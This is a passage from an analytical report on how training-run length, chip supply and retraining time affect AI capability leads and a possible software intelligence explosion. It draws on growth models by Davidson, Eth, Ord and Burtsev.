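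The longest run gives the strongest model but not the largest lead. A three-month run gives a slightly larger lead than a twelve-month run, and the four months of preparation would use up much of the lead if the chips could have trained something useful in the meantime. Rivals can also narrow the lead by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress found that Chinese labs recover about half of the gap this way. An actor would have to keep its model away from rivals to preserve the full lead.

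Compute may raise capability faster than this, because Gundlach's work suggests that much of the measured algorithmic progress depends on larger runs. If algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year at constant scale, a tenfold increase in compute equals 13 months of ordinary progress. The three-month and twelve-month runs would then each give the actor with a third of the chips a lead of about 8 months.

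A stronger model could take longer if compute accounts for less of recent progress than the central estimate implies. In Ho and colleagues' highest calibration, algorithms improve 20-fold a year, and a tenfold increase in compute is worth only 6 months of progress. The same actor would then finish a three-month run about 2 months ahead and a twelve-month run about 3 months behind. Faster progress in the field would also reduce the number of months that a given amount of compute is worth. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174 on the capabilities index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though they caution that it is a single data point.

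Text could also run short. At 20 tokens per parameter, the three-month run on a third of the world's chips needs about 410 trillion tokens, which is just within Epoch AI's estimate of 500 trillion for the indexed web. The twelve-month run needs about 930 trillion, or nearly 1.5 quadrillion with all of the world's chips. The actor would then have to repeat text, generate it with other models or train a larger model on less text than is optimal. Much of the web is also of poor quality, so shorter runs could face a shortage too. The conversion is therefore most doubtful for the longest runs, where the calculated gains are largest.

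## Growth models: retraining time when AI research speeds up

The plans for consolidated chips assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If AI systems took over AI research, algorithms could improve much faster, which would matter most to an actor with a fixed stock of chips. But most new methods help only after a developer has trained a model with them, and training takes months.

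Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a constant amount of hardware. They use "software" to mean everything except the chips, including algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around a model. Better software gives a developer more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But improvements also get harder to find, which counteracts this feedback.

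They illustrate the two forces with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

In this example, the second researcher starts work as soon as the second paper is finished. The objection is that a developer would first have to train a new model. If each generation needs a three-month training run, new generations can't arrive more than once every three months, however fast the research goes.

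AI progress might not accelerate even without the delay from retraining. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the feedback from AI progress to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. The growth models with retraining time start later, when AI systems have fully automated AI research.

### The growth model

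Tom Davidson analysed the objection in March 2025, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He labelled it a rough research note and expressed less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. It uses a standard economic model of research, for which Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the equations:

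rate of software progress = constant × (research input)^λ × S^(1 − β)

research input = (AI labour)^α × (compute for experiments)^(1 − α).

S is the level of software. AI labour is proportional to S, and compute stays constant. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Together, the equations give

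growth rate of S ∝ S^(αλ − β).

If αλ is greater than β, progress accelerates, and its pace doubles each time software has doubled

N = 1 ÷ (αλ − β)

times. Davidson's very rough estimate of N is 5, though it could be as low as 2 or above 10.

To include retraining, he treats each generation as two steps: improving the software and then training a model with it. The pace doubles only when both steps take half as long. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the time for the first step. Developers can halve the second with one more doubling, which lets them train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five. Training runs get steadily shorter because developers use part of each efficiency gain for speed instead of capability.

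With these numbers, the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises N from 1 to 2, and the acceleration takes about 70% longer. The model probably overstates the delay in one respect, because it puts software improvement and training one after the other, while real researchers would keep improving software during a run.

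Davidson and Houlden made the same change, from N to N + 1, in a simulation that samples the uncertain parameters and limits how good software can get, and it hardly affected the results. The chance of fitting at least three years of ordinary AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress, the chances were 19% and 17%. One reason retraining doesn't lower these chances is that developers can lengthen their runs again when progress slows, which softens the slowdown.

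This is weaker evidence than it looks, because N is 20 at the simulation's median parameters (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25), so raising it to 21 makes little difference. The simulation's starting pace also already accounts for training time.

### The spreadsheet model

Davidson's second model gives much longer delays. It starts just after a developer has used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train the first system that can do all AI research. From then on, the developer uses half of its chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the system. In the version without retraining, it uses all the chips for research, and every improvement takes effect at once.

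Algorithmic efficiency at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote. The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite capability, which stands in for whatever limit would actually stop progress.

| N | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
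| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the episode about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Davidson concludes that, unless the parameters are very extreme, the episode lasts over ten months with a 100-day first run and over seven months with a 30-day one.

The length of the first run matters because the system's capability depends on all the training it has had. Half the chips would need 200 days to match a 100-day run at unchanged efficiency, but only 60 days to match a 30-day run. Better algorithms therefore take longer to show in the system's capability when the first run was long. In the 100-day case, total effective training compute reaches 2.5 times its starting value after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (These are the figures in the note's table. Its text gives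 100 times for day 200, which doesn't fit.)

Davidson attributes the gap between his two models to their different starting assumptions. In the growth model, AI takes over research gradually, and developers have already shortened their runs by the time progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheet model starts when progress is already ten times as fast but the latest run still took 100 days, as might happen if automation came suddenly.

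The evidence so far is mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, which suggests gradual automation. But the largest training runs with known lengths stayed at about three months through early 2025, with no sign that developers were shortening them.

Two features of the spreadsheet model make its results hard to interpret. First, using half the chips for training halves the speed of research, which would by itself double the length of the episode. That probably explains most of the delay after a 30-day run. Second, the system never retrains from scratch but incorporates every new algorithm while keeping what it has learned. This is optimistic for new architectures, because the benefit of reusing weights fades quickly. Ege Erdil has built a version that retrains from scratch, but the note does not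 include its results.

### Ways to improve AI systems without a long run

Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could avoid much of the wait by writing better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work with other models), briefly fine-tuning an existing model, or modifying parts of it. An analysis they cite found that a single innovation of this kind often improves results in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase.

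A fivefold gain equals a little over two months of progress when algorithms double in efficiency every month. Developers may not be able to keep finding such gains for the same underlying model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an AI system can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but expects the gains to run out quickly if the model doesn't change. Making models cheaper to run has a similar problem. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, if only efficiency improves, tasks that AI can't yet do eventually hold back progress.

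Eth and Davidson also consider a switch to AI that needs little or no training, such as systems that AI researchers design explicitly. They offer no evidence that this would work, so it is hard to give it much weight.

Their last suggestion is to shorten the runs themselves. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can train for a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute as before. Developers would also have more reason to finish early, since models would soon be out of date. If algorithms double in efficiency every month, Epoch AI's 1/g rule gives a best run length of only about six weeks.

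Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they call this an open question. The answer depends heavily on how short developers can make a training run.

### Shorter runs on the same chips

Davidson assumes in his growth model that halving a training run's compute halves its duration. He warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't parallelise training well enough, but he doesn't estimate how much. The hardware limits allow a rough estimate, which is new in this report.

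Suppose a developer with a fixed stock of chips cuts its runs from 100 days to 10. If it can still use all its chips without losing utilization, the shorter run has a tenth of the compute. If it was already at the utilization cliff, it can either keep using all its chips at lower utilization, which leaves about a sixteenth of the compute, or use only as many chips as it can without losing utilization, which leaves a hundredth. On H100s, using fewer chips cuts the largest run from 2.5×10^28 FLOP to 2.5×10^26, less than Grok 3 used.

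The next table shows how much more efficient algorithms have to become before the ten-day run produces a model as strong as the 100-day run did.

| Chips used in the ten-day run | Gain needed | Time needed at threefold progress a year | Time needed if efficiency doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock, still below the cliff | 10-fold | 25 months | 3.3 months |
| Fixed stock, already at the cliff for 100 days | 16-fold | 30 months | 4 months |
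| Only chips that work without loss | 100-fold | 50 months | 6.6 months |

At ordinary rates of progress, a developer would wait years before a ten-day run could match its last model. If efficiency doubles every month, the wait would be only a few months, even under the square law. With Eth and Davidson's 30-fold gain, the developer could still make the run a third as long, but under the square law the new model would have 3.3 times the effective compute of the old one instead of ten times.

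A developer with fewer than about 290,000 H100s can use them all in a ten-day run without reaching the ceiling. But the run of 10^29 FLOP in Davidson's spreadsheet is, by a rough estimate, about the largest that current racks could complete in three months, so his developer would reach the ceiling as soon as it tried to train faster.

The square law also changes the growth model, because halving the length of a run cuts its compute to a quarter instead of half. Software efficiency then has to improve fourfold to keep the AI model equally capable, which takes two doublings instead of one. The pace of progress therefore doubles after N + 2 doublings of software efficiency.

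| N without retraining | Extra time if half the compute takes half the time | Extra time under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 19% | 37% |
| 2 | 42% | 84% |
| 1 | 71% | 142% |

The ceiling roughly doubles the delay but doesn't stop the acceleration, as long as software keeps improving. Davidson's main conclusion therefore holds under the square law too.

How long software could keep improving is a separate question. With N = 5, software would have to become a million times more efficient for runs to shorten from 100 days to 10, or ten million times under the square law. Only a factor of 10 of that gain, or 100 under the square law, goes toward shortening the runs, and the rest makes the models more capable.

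Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches a limit. At the low end of that range, runs would never get much shorter than ten days. At the high end, they could shrink to 5 hours, or to 12 hours under the square law. (Davidson and Houlden measure software in somewhat different units, and they expect improvements to get harder to find near the limit, so runs would probably shrink less than this.)

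Some efficiency gains could also disappear as runs get smaller. Eth and Davidson mention that researchers may have found many past improvements because each increase in hardware allowed methods that hadn't worked before. On a fixed stock of chips, compute per run instead shrinks as runs get shorter. The transformer's advantage, for instance, was much smaller in the smaller runs that Gundlach and colleagues tested. If new methods behave like this, making up for shorter runs requires larger gains than the table suggests.

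Other stages may not shrink as fast as pretraining. If the developers of Olmo 3.1 Think had cut pretraining time tenfold and changed nothing else, the whole process would still have taken 35 days, down from 77. AI researchers could remove much of the waiting between stages, but reinforcement learning also consists of steps that must happen in order.

Preparing data may also take longer. According to a later Forethought article, AI systems above human level will have to produce better data than any that exists now. The retraining models include no time for this.

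### Progress once runs stop getting shorter

In most economic models of an intelligence explosion, improvement is continuous, and capability can reach infinity at a definite date. Ord instead models improvement as a series of separate steps, and calls the time from one improved system to the next the generation time. In his model, capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many generations fit into the time before it. His main argument is that they cannot fit if the generation time has a minimum.

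Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if generation times shrink fast enough. If the first generation takes half a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, capability can't reach infinity by any given date, however much each generation improves on the last.

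Ord applies this to Eth and Davidson's proposal for ever-shorter runs, and expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. If each generation then multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would be exponential. That could still be extremely fast. If each generation took one month and tripled effective compute, effective compute would grow about 500,000-fold in a year. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while generation times fall, then become fast exponential growth, and finally level off.

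Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a model in which each improvement speeds up research only after a delay. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result R. Improvements build on each other if R is greater than 1, whatever the length of the delay. But even with unlimited research speed, their effect can grow at a rate of no more than

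ln R ÷ (length of the development cycle).

If R is 2 and a cycle takes three months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every three months. Burtsev doesn't estimate R for any real developer, and he presents his scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. His result supports Davidson's view that retraining alone doesn't determine whether progress accelerates, but it also shows that retraining can strictly limit how fast progress accelerates.

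In Davidson's growth model, a minimum run length matters mostly near the end, because the time left shrinks in proportion to the length of a run. By the time runs have fallen from 100 days to 10, nine tenths of the predicted time has passed, and with N = 5 the effective compute of each new model has grown 100,000-fold. A ten-day minimum would therefore leave most of the predicted acceleration intact. If runs couldn't get much shorter than three months, developers would get at most about four new generations a year, and faster research could only make each one a bigger improvement.

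Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. The run lengths published so far can't show whether the largest runs have started to shorten as AI does more of the research.
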